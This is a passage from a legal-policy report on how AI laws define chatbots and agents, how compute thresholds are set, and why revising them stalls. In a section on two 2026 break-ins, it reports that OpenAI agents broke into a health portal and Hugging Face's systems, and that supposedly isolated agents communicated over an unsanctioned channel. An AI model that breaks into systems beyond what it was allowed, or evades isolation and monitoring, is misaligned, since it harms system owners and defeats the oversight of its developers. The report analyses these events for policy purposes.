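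Because the definition uses the word "capable", a product can fall under it without being designed to meet emotional needs, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. ZwillGen concludes that the law probably reaches most general-purpose language models on the market. SB 243 excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, a business's operations or technical assistance. The coding agent fits that exclusion and wouldn't meet the definition anyway. The exclusion doesn't cover a general assistant that writes code but also discusses its user's divorce.

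If the purchasing agent's maker has limited it to finding and buying goods, it can hardly sustain a relationship, so California's law probably would not cover it. If it is a general assistant with an email account, the law would cover it on ZwillGen's reading, and the exemption for a business's operational purposes does not obviously extend to a private purchase. The duty to disclose then depends on whether "a reasonable person interacting with" the chatbot would take it for a human. That person need not be the user, so the van's owner could arguably claim the notice. Whether the owner learns that he is negotiating with software would therefore depend on whether the same software could also act as a companion, which has no bearing on the negotiation.

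New York uses a longer test. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the section of business law that sets the trigger, an AI companion must be designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing three things:

- keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange;
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a response to the user's prompt;
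- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A typical companion app does all three. An app that discusses feelings only when the user raises them first could fall outside the definition, even if its users become just as attached. The coding agent and the purchasing agent don't meet the definition, and New York also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency or technical assistance. The stranger has no claim either, because a "user" is somebody who uses the companion for personal purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader, since that definition doesn't mention stored history or unsolicited prompts.

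China's rule targets emotional attachment directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) and four other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* in April, effective 15 July. The measures cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if these involve no such interaction.

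Providers of these services must warn users after every two hours of continuous use and may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They must assess a service's safety when they launch it, when they add features, when new technology changes it substantially, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These rules plainly cover the companion app, but they don't cover the other two systems.

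| Law | Companion app | Coding agent with no human interlocutor | Purchasing agent that emails a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | In | Out, unless people can instruct it or reply to it directly | In; must disclose that it is an AI and for whom it acts |
| California SB 243 | In | Out | Doubtful; turns on whether it could also act as a companion |
| New York companion law | In, if it has all three features | Out | Out |
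| China's interim measures | In | Out | Out |

Drafters wrote the companion chatbot laws out of concern about dependence and self-harm. An agent that buys vans causes neither, so its omission isn't a defect in those laws. The omission matters if legislators believe that a law on chatbots has dealt with agents as well.

### The "agents" that ByteDance and Alibaba removed

Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (July 2026) reported that the two companies would withdraw customisable AI characters from their main assistants, Qwen and Doubao, on the day the measures took effect. Other headlines called these products "agents", which could suggest that a chatbot rule had been applied to AI agents. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* explains that they were personas created by individual users, mostly for companionship,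 and had little to do with AI agents in the general sense. The rule therefore applied to chatbots, as its drafters intended.

The companies were responding to an unclear trigger. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* calls the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" murky and notes that providers must largely judge it for themselves. The owners of Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March, and Qwen, which had about 166 million, removed the characters that existed purely for companionship and left their general assistants alone. Tencent did the same, having dropped the personas from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June.

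That distinction was convenient, but users can confide in a general assistant too. Just Security gives the example of a study bot that becomes a friend and finds no clear way to classify it under the measures. Meanwhile, ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller companion apps kept running. Because the trigger was emotional interaction, the largest platforms removed a feature and some of the demand moved elsewhere.

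China also has a separate measure on AI agents, which Zhao lists in *China's new AI rules* among three developments that month. With separate rules, officials at least don't have to apply a rule about loneliness to software that makes purchases.

### Models, systems and the software between them

The AI Act also regulates models and systems separately, a division that is less simple than chatbots made it seem. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built with it, including an interface and any tools. The duties triggered by 10^25 operations apply to the model, and Article 50 and the high-risk rules apply to the system.

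An ordinary chatbot is a text box connected to a model, so the product and the model are nearly the same thing. An agent has much more software around the model, which developers call a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools and memory, and runs it in a loop so that each result leads to the next action.

A scaffold can raise capability without changing a single parameter. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the model completes each one correctly with probability 0.95. If one mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is

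0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

Now add a scaffold that checks each step and, after a failure, undoes it and lets the model try once more. If the two attempts are independent, a step fails only when both fail, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The chance of finishing becomes

(1 − 0.0025)^20 ≈ 0.95.

The same model, with the same training compute, now finishes the task 95% of the time instead of 36%. Real scaffolds do worse, because retries have the same limits as any repeated attempts and checks miss some mistakes. Ansari even places an agent's capability in the scaffold "as much as the model".

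The company that writes the scaffold may have very few duties. It has done no training, so the one-third rule does not make it a provider of the modified model. It does become the provider of a system, but its duties in that role depend on the system's purpose. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers areas such as employment, policing and access to essential services. A scaffold that makes a model better at breaking into computer networks does not fall under Annex III for that reason alone. Its builder might have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and do little else under these parts of the Act.

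The model's developer still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a careful developer will test the model with good tools attached, but it can't test a scaffold that somebody writes six months later. Ansari cites Kontosis's argument that the Act's focus on models gives upstream developers duties but leaves responsibility for harm after deployment largely unresolved.

A more sensible division would require a new assessment for any substantial new scaffold, whoever wrote it. But "substantial" is hard to define. Developers change scaffolds weekly, so requiring an assessment for every new tool would overwhelm both them and the regulator with paperwork.

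### Linked agents as one system

The European Commission has begun to address a related problem, which is that a company can divide a high-risk task among several programs. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in parts in May 2026, treat several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose or if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The same principle applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

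Suppose a company uses three agents to handle job applications. One extracts facts from each CV, the next ranks the candidates and the last sends the rejections. Under the draft, the three together are a recruitment system, so they are high-risk. This holds even though the first and third look like clerical tools on their own, and the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The law firm Freshfields describes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. A program that converts the CVs to a common file format might qualify. The system would still be high-risk if a manager approved each rejection, because human involvement doesn't change its purpose.

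The draft also tightens the concept of intended purpose. If a provider's materials present an agent as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. A provider that markets an agent for any office work therefore couldn't avoid high-risk classification just by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service. This closes a loophole, but it could also make a general agent high-risk even for a customer who uses it only to book dental appointments. Providers can avoid that result by stating clear limits in all their materials, and some will presumably do so without changing what the agent can do.

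Assessing linked agents as one system works best when somebody designed them as one. A provider must classify a system before putting it on the market, but an agent may select other agents to work with while it is running. If a user's agent combines one company's document reader with another company's ranking service to sort applications, nobody chose that combination before release. It isn't clear who would have to register it, test it or keep its records.

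The Commission published the guidelines as a draft. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, it took comments until 23 July 2026 and scheduled the final version for the end of the year. The final version will not bind the courts. The start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses has been postponed to December 2027.

### Whether broad wording is enough

Some lawyers and officials can reasonably doubt that agents need new legislation. The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". SB 243 defines artificial intelligence in nearly the same terms. An agent that edits code or buys a van fits both definitions. With general wording, legislators don't have to amend the law each time the industry renames its products, and a statute that named "agents" in 2024 might already define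 them wrongly.

The European Commission's guidelines extend Article 50(1) of the AI Act to agents by interpretation. Conventus Law notes that the Act never uses the word "agent" and that the Commission had earlier considered adding agentic concepts through the Digital Omnibus but decided against it. National authorities can follow the Commission's interpretation, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS already refers to agents in its explanation of the article.

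Article 50(1) requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, but not whom the AI is acting for, which the van's owner probably cares about most. The Commission added that requirement in guidance, but the Court of Justice of the European Union could reject it. Conventus Law wrote that the May draft extended disclosure for agents from cases where interaction is certain to cases where it is plausible, and called the change a meaningful expansion.

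A larger difficulty is that a definition decides only whether the rest of a law applies. If the law's duties were written for conversation, an agent can meet the definition without having to do anything useful. For example, telling a network administrator that an intruder is an AI does not keep it out. The useful duties for an agent concern its permissions, records of its actions and somebody's ability to stop it. A broader definition is enough for the purchasing agent, whose main risk in this example is misleading a stranger, but for the coding agent the law would also need different duties.

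### Two break-ins as legal tests

Two events in 2026 cast doubt on the fourth assumption, that duties can wait until release. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the second attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

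None of the laws on conversational AI covered an agent breaking into a network. Article 50(1) and China's measures did not yet apply. California's and New York's companion laws were in force, but they cover only AI that offers companionship. The rules on advanced models were the only ones left that might apply.

| Rule | In force at the time? | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
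| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay |
| California SB 53, incident reports | Yes | Developer of a frontier model | Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it |
| California SB 53, internal use | Yes | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Address catastrophic risk from internal use in its safety framework; send the state regular summaries of its assessments |
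| New York RAISE Act | No; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Nothing yet |

Whether Article 55 applied depends partly on which model the agents used. If the model carried systemic risk and OpenAI had already placed it on the European market, the company had duties for it. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could point to Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before release. The European Commission notes that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The evaluation probably doesn't count as such testing, even though it reached Hugging Face's servers, because the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory and this evaluation was supposed to stay isolated.

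There is a reasonable argument that the Act already covers some models before release. Ansari cites work by Pistillo which finds that the Act applies, with only narrow exceptions, to AI systems used inside a company, though Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would operate once a model is running. The Commission also expects developers to give notice of a systemic-risk model before training it, so it doesn't think every duty begins at release. The argument is stronger for an unreleased model that writes most of a company's software than for one undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, which is easier to describe as research.

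Even if the model had been released, it would be unclear whether the break-in was a "serious incident". The Act limits the term to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The July attack might qualify if the agents reached Europeans' personal data or seriously damaged Hugging Face's property. The Medicare case fits less well, since European law would not normally cover Australian patients' records. Drafters with agents in mind would probably have listed unauthorised access to someone else's computers as a separate category.

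California's SB 53 comes closer to covering internal use. It requires a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risks from models used only in-house, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. OpenAI does not publish whether its models passed 10^26 operations, but if they did, this duty applied before and during both events. The duty is to plan and assess, however, and the separate duty to report a particular event has a much higher trigger.

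SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage meets none of these three definitions.

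The fourth kind is a model that deceives its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The July attack could fit this description. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. The exception for evaluations might not help OpenAI, because the test was of hacking skill, not of whether agents would deceive the company running it. But a regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, which is not quite the same as showing that they used a forbidden channel. If the attack did qualify, OpenAI's deadline to report it, 15 days after discovery, passed on 4 August. SB 53 exempts these reports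 from public-records requests, so outsiders may never learn whether a company filed one.

For the Medicare portal, the duties depend largely on who was running the agent. If OpenAI was using it internally, the analysis is the same as for July, with less reason to think that either reporting duty applied. If a customer had set it a task, the model's release status would no longer limit OpenAI's duties as its developer, which would apply in full but still cover only incidents serious enough to meet the same definitions. The customer would have had almost no duties under the AI Act, because no provider lists accessing a health portal without permission as an intended purpose.

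Data-protection law is clearer in both cases, but it applies to a different party. Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. European law has a similar rule. If the agents reached personal data, those duties fall on the portal's operator and Hugging Face, neither of which had any control over the agents.

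## How thresholds are revised and why revision stalls

A government can change an outdated trigger through new legislation, a delegated act (an EU measure through which the European Commission changes specified parts of a law), an agency rule, guidance or an executive order. The quickest route takes a day, and the slowest can take more than ten years. The revision lag, which is the time between a trigger becoming outdated and a corrected version taking effect, also includes the time officials take to notice the problem and decide what to do. In the EU, that decision has already taken longer than the procedure would.

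### Five routes and how long they take

Legislation usually gives the most people a chance to block a revision. An EU law needs a proposal from the Commission and approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. A US federal law must pass the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end a filibuster, and the president can veto it. A California bill must pass both chambers, and the governor can veto it.

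Article 97 of the AI Act sets out a shorter path for delegated acts. The Commission consults experts from the member states, normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment, and adopts the act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. They can reject the act but can't rewrite it. Rejecting it takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so no single country has a veto.

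A US agency can act only under an existing statute. It publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule. The White House reviews important rules, Congress can overturn them, and companies can challenge them in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

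Regulators can revise guidance without a legislative vote. The European Commission raised its indicative threshold for general-purpose models tenfold between opening its consultation in April 2025 and publishing the final guidelines in July. A president can issue an executive order alone, though a court can block it and the next president can revoke it.

| Route | Who can stop it | Example | Growth of the largest training run in that time, at fivefold a year |
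|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Courts; a later president | Revocation of Executive Order 14110: one day | None |
| Guidance | Nobody formally, but courts can disregard it | Commission guidelines: 3 months from consultation to publication | 1.5× |
| Delegated act | Parliament or the Council | 3 to 6 months of scrutiny, after drafting | 1.5× to 2.2× |
| EU legislation | Parliament or the Council | Digital Omnibus on AI: 8 months from proposal to entry into force | 3× |
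| State legislation | Either chamber; the governor | California's SB 53: 12 months from introduction to taking effect | 5× |
| US agency rule | White House, Congress, courts | 4 years on average in the 2009 sample | 625× |

The legislative examples are relatively fast. The AI Act itself took more than three years, from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. If an American agency began an average rulemaking with a threshold that correctly tracked frontier models, the threshold would be useless by the time the agency finished.

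Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes this mismatch in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter in a book on the pacing problem. He argues that legal rules assume a fairly static world, so they fit less well as technology changes, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. A fixed compute threshold is close to a textbook example of the first problem. SB 53 and the Digital Omnibus, which each took a year or less, fit the second less well. Two quick laws don't refute a claim about institutions in general, but they make it difficult to blame an unrevised threshold on slow lawmaking alone.

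### Why agencies avoid reopening a rule

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the administrative lawyer Thomas McGarity offered an explanation for why American agencies are slow to make and revise rules. Rulemaking by notice and comment began as a fairly simple procedure. Courts then started to demand detailed justifications for technical choices, and presidents and Congress added economic and other analyses. McGarity argued that the accumulated burden made agencies reluctant to start new rules or to reopen finished ones when the facts changed. Agencies turned instead to guidance, which is quicker but gives the public less of a say.

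Compute thresholds would be unusually hard to defend in court. If an agency chose 10^25 FLOP, a challenger could ask why it hadn't chosen 8 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25, and no scaling law justifies one number over the others. The agency would have to defend its choice again at every revision.

The only federal attempt to put a compute threshold for reporting into a regulation fits the theory reasonably well. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations to apply until Commerce defined them. Commerce published a proposed rule in September 2024 that kept the same number, but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

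The planned updates never happened. California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26, which its first drafters expected an agency to replace.

One unfinished rule is weak evidence, and researchers dispute how common ossification is. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined decades of rules from the Interior Department's agencies. It found that the agencies could still issue many rules fairly quickly, and that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was mixed and weak. But the 2009 sample consisted of significant rules, which attract more opposition, and a rule that decides which AI companies owe safety duties would probably resemble those.

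### The European power nobody has used

The AI Act's drafters expected its threshold to become outdated. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make an amendment necessary.

Those two examples can support opposite changes, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper large runs are a reason to raise it. The phrase "state of the art" suggests the threshold should follow the leading models, which favours raising it, but a Commission official could defend either change under this wording.

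The bigger weakness is that "when necessary" sets no deadline. The Commission must act when a change is needed, but it also makes the first judgement about whether one is.

By the summer of 2025 a change looked likely. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 July that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a developer contest the presumption of systemic risk, so these experts presumably wanted a mechanism that was broader or easier to use. The Commission could change the threshold without new legislation, so it preferred to keep the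 matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

In October the Commission's own science service published the study recommending 10^26. Four months later, a review of the compute threshold was still on the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by MLex. The top priority was a measure on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. According to the note, work on the criteria for systemic risk was moved to a lower-priority group, although the Commission would need those criteria to identify dangerous models below the threshold.

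A review doesn't commit the Commission to changing anything. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't promised any change, although experts and EU governments had urged it to act.

The Commission still started enforcing the rules in August. In October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to the news site Arab48. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments, citing its coverage of a model's whole life cycle and the advice of a 60-member scientific panel. Both provide flexibility, but neither changes which developers must come forward on their own.

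At the start of December 2026, 16 months after the plan to brief governments, the threshold still appeared to be 10^25 and no amending act had been announced. At the growth rates used for the table, the largest training runs would have become about 8.6 times as large in those 16 months. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of 4.3. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in December, the new threshold would probably not apply before March 2027, or before June if the scrutiny period were extended.

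### A whole law in eight months

During the same 16 months, the EU proposed, negotiated and brought into force an amending law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, mainly to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the later steps. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, the Council promised on 13 May to accept an agreed text, and the full Parliament voted for it on 16 June. The law is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July.

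One round of talks ended without a deal because Parliament and the governments could not agree about machinery and medical devices, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. But the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August, and the negotiators knew that without an agreement companies would have to obey rules for which the technical standards were missing. They finished six days before that deadline.

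The Commission requested those standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first standard appeared only in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but left its compute threshold unchanged. The amendments follow the order of the Act's articles and go from Article 50 straight to Article 56, skipping Article 51, which contains the threshold.

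Leaving the threshold out was defensible. A dispute over the 10^26 figure could have held up the postponement, as the dispute over machinery did, and the Commission already had the power to change the figure. Adding the threshold late would also have been difficult, because by June Parliament was voting on a finished deal. Parliament adopted none of the 14 further amendments that two political groups tabled.

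However, keeping the threshold separate also meant that it had no deadline. The Omnibus does set one for a different problem, requiring the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 to address overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety rules.

A deadline doesn't guarantee action, but others can enforce it. An EU law on biocides, the chemicals that kill pests and germs, required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting substances by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. Under Article 51(3), by contrast, a government that wanted to sue would first have to prove that an amendment was necessary, and the governments don't agree on what "necessary" means here.

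In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus avoided the hard questions. She calls its changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act overregulates, so she would not necessarily want a tighter threshold. Still, the Omnibus supports a narrower version of her point, since legislators found it easier to agree on new dates than on how the Act should classify AI. The Omnibus did make some substantive changes, including bans on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

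### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a version of this predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change how it develops but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's dilemma concerns controlling technologies, but it applies fairly well to amending numbers in statutes. In 2023 the negotiators could have written almost any figure into the AI Act, because hardly any company had a stake in the exact value, but they knew little about reasoning models or distillation. By 2026 regulators know much more, while developers have organised their compliance around the 10^25 threshold and governments have taken sides.

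Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they prove wrong. Article 51(3) follows that advice in principle, since changing the threshold requires no new legislation or equipment and so avoids most of the expense that worried him. Revision is still politically difficult, and people still disagree about whether the threshold should identify the leading models or every model above a fixed level of danger. An official who doesn't know which purpose the threshold serves can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

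### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update them. These include "frontier model", which has a threshold of 10^26 operations, and "large frontier developer", which has a revenue threshold of $500 million. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this.

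The department can't change any of these definitions itself. It reports to the legislature, which need not act on the report, and any amendment then goes to the governor. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, more than two years after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. With efficiency tripling each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when he signed would by then take about 8.4 × 10^24. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately, but only by a two-thirds vote.

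The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. This would have made revision faster but given unelected officials control over who is regulated. SB 53 leaves the threshold to elected legislators and ensures that someone raises the question of revising it each year. The EU's arrangement does not ensure this. Combining the approaches of SB 1047 and SB 53 would give an official a yearly date for reviewing the threshold and the power to change it.

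### Whether Congress will freeze the states

State legislators can revise their triggers only if federal law lets them. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could void SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, or it could leave both laws and their compute thresholds in force but stop the states from updating them.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the Trump administration's attempts to limit state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that conflicting state laws are pre-empted.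 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, disputes that a president or an agency has this power.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 deals with risk transparency and incident reporting.

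That wording could apply to a revised threshold. If California lowered its figure from 10^26 to 10^25, the duties would stay the same, but dozens of models and perhaps several developers would face them for the first time. A newly covered developer could plausibly argue that the obligations were new to it. Raising the figure would create no new obligations, so the bill would let states loosen their triggers but might stop them from tightening them.

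"Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at a panel in December, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that he wants one national standard, because states could adopt different definitions of AI products and leave companies unsure which rules apply. Three years is long enough to put a fixed threshold badly out of date, but fifty legislatures updating their own thresholds every year would be a nuisance, especially for small developers.

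The elections of 3 November 2026 made a freeze less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects pre-emption by Congress to become "far less likely", because Democratic bills generally treat federal rules as a minimum. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one.

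That would reverse the bias in the earlier text. A state could set its compute threshold below the federal figure, but setting it higher would achieve nothing because the federal duties would still apply. Someone would also have to decide what "more protective" means for a law with two tests. A state that lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations but raised its revenue test to $2 billion would protect its residents more from some developers and less from others.

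The Democrats still can't pass such a bill alone. They are four votes short of ending a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate, and points to defence and spending bills, which presidents find hard to veto, as another way to pass one.

Supporters of pre-emption can use the same bills before the new Congress meets in January. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) warns that the language often reappears in must-pass legislation after separate proposals fail. But it failed there too in July 2025, when the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Most likely, the federal government will have no compute threshold in 2027 and the states will remain free to revise theirs, unless a court accepts one of the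 administration's theories.

### Is it easier to raise a threshold than to lower it?

People who distrust revision often assume that it will only loosen the rules. A higher threshold spares particular companies specific costs, and those companies can ask their governments for it. The people a lower threshold would protect, such as patients of a hospital that hackers would otherwise have shut down, don't know who they are, so they don't ask for one.

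The push by France and Germany is good evidence for the first half of the argument, about who asks for changes to thresholds. Both governments reportedly wanted to help their own companies, and no government of comparable size is known to have asked for a lower threshold. US export controls on computers also fit, since officials repeatedly raised the thresholds as hardware improved.

Evidence about who succeeds is weaker. The Commission has not raised the threshold, despite pressure from the EU's two largest economies and a recommendation from its own scientists. If corporate lobbying were enough, this should have been one of the easiest cases. The Commission did raise its separate indicative threshold, but this is little evidence about lobbying, because its stated reason was a flaw in its own earlier estimate.

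Other recent changes have both loosened and tightened AI rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a version based on notices, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The Omnibus delayed costly duties but also added new bans after public anger about apps that undress people in photographs. Tightening seems feasible when the harm has already happened and voters can picture it, which is rarely true of the harms that early-warning thresholds are meant to catch.

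Companies don't all want the same thing either. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, a developer whose best model used 5 × 10^26 would get relief for its older models, but its best model would stay regulated while some competing models trained with less compute would no longer be. That developer might prefer the current threshold. Developers whose strongest models fall between the two thresholds would benefit most clearly.

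Lowering a threshold is also harder than raising one for practical reasons unrelated to lobbying. After a rise, companies that fall below the new threshold can stop meeting the requirements. After a cut, the regulator has to find developers that never had to notify it, give them time to comply and hire people to read their reports. Some of that delay is necessary to be fair to developers, since they may have planned training runs around the old figure.

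Raising a threshold appears easier to propose and carry out than lowering it, but Europe's experience suggests that leaving it unchanged is easiest.

### The case for going slowly

A developer has to plan around a threshold well before training starts. If a company planned a run of 2 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26 and the Commission lowered the threshold below that figure halfway through, the company would have to set up evaluations, security and incident reporting in a hurry or abandon the run. One of the main reasons for counting operations is that developers can tell in advance whether the rules will apply, and frequent changes would remove that advantage.

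However, a threshold can change and still be predictable if developers know the date and can plan for it. Since July 2025, developers in Europe have had a threshold that governments and experts openly describe as outdated, without knowing when it will change or by how much, which is hard to defend on grounds of legal certainty.

The stronger argument for writing the number into a statute is that it protects against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Every review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the number, and a large company can send staff to all of them, while a patients' group can't. If the number is in a statute, those who want to change it must win a public vote in the legislature. This protection is limited, since Colorado's legislature rewrote its whole law within two years. Some companies also profit from an outdated threshold, particularly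 those whose efficient models fall just below it, so a captured regulator might leave it unchanged.

Executive Order 14110 better illustrates the risk of making thresholds easy to change. It set the first American compute threshold, which lasted only 15 months because a new president could revoke the order with a signature. The statutes that copied its number have outlasted it largely because they are harder to change.

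## Computing thresholds in export control since the 1990s

American export officials have revised a computing threshold many times. In 1992 a company needed a licence to export a computer that scored above 195 on an official scale of performance. By 2002 the limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 on the same scale, nearly a thousand times as high. The scale measured a machine's speed, whereas training compute thresholds count the total operations in a training run. Both are technical proxies for danger, and the export limits went out of date for some of the same reasons as training compute thresholds.

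### What MTOPS measured

The scale was composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from a computer's design, without running any programs. They took each processor's peak rate, gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers (a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one) and combined the processors' rates into a total lower than their simple sum. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, explained in its September 1998 report *Export Controls* that a higher figure meant greater raw performance, but not necessarily better performance on a given task.

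The government wanted to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons designers and military commanders. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history for the Congressional Research Service, a country with data from past nuclear tests could use simulations to run fewer new tests and hide its progress. A country without such data would gain much less, however fast its computers were. Computing speed was therefore only loosely linked to danger from the start, as training compute is.

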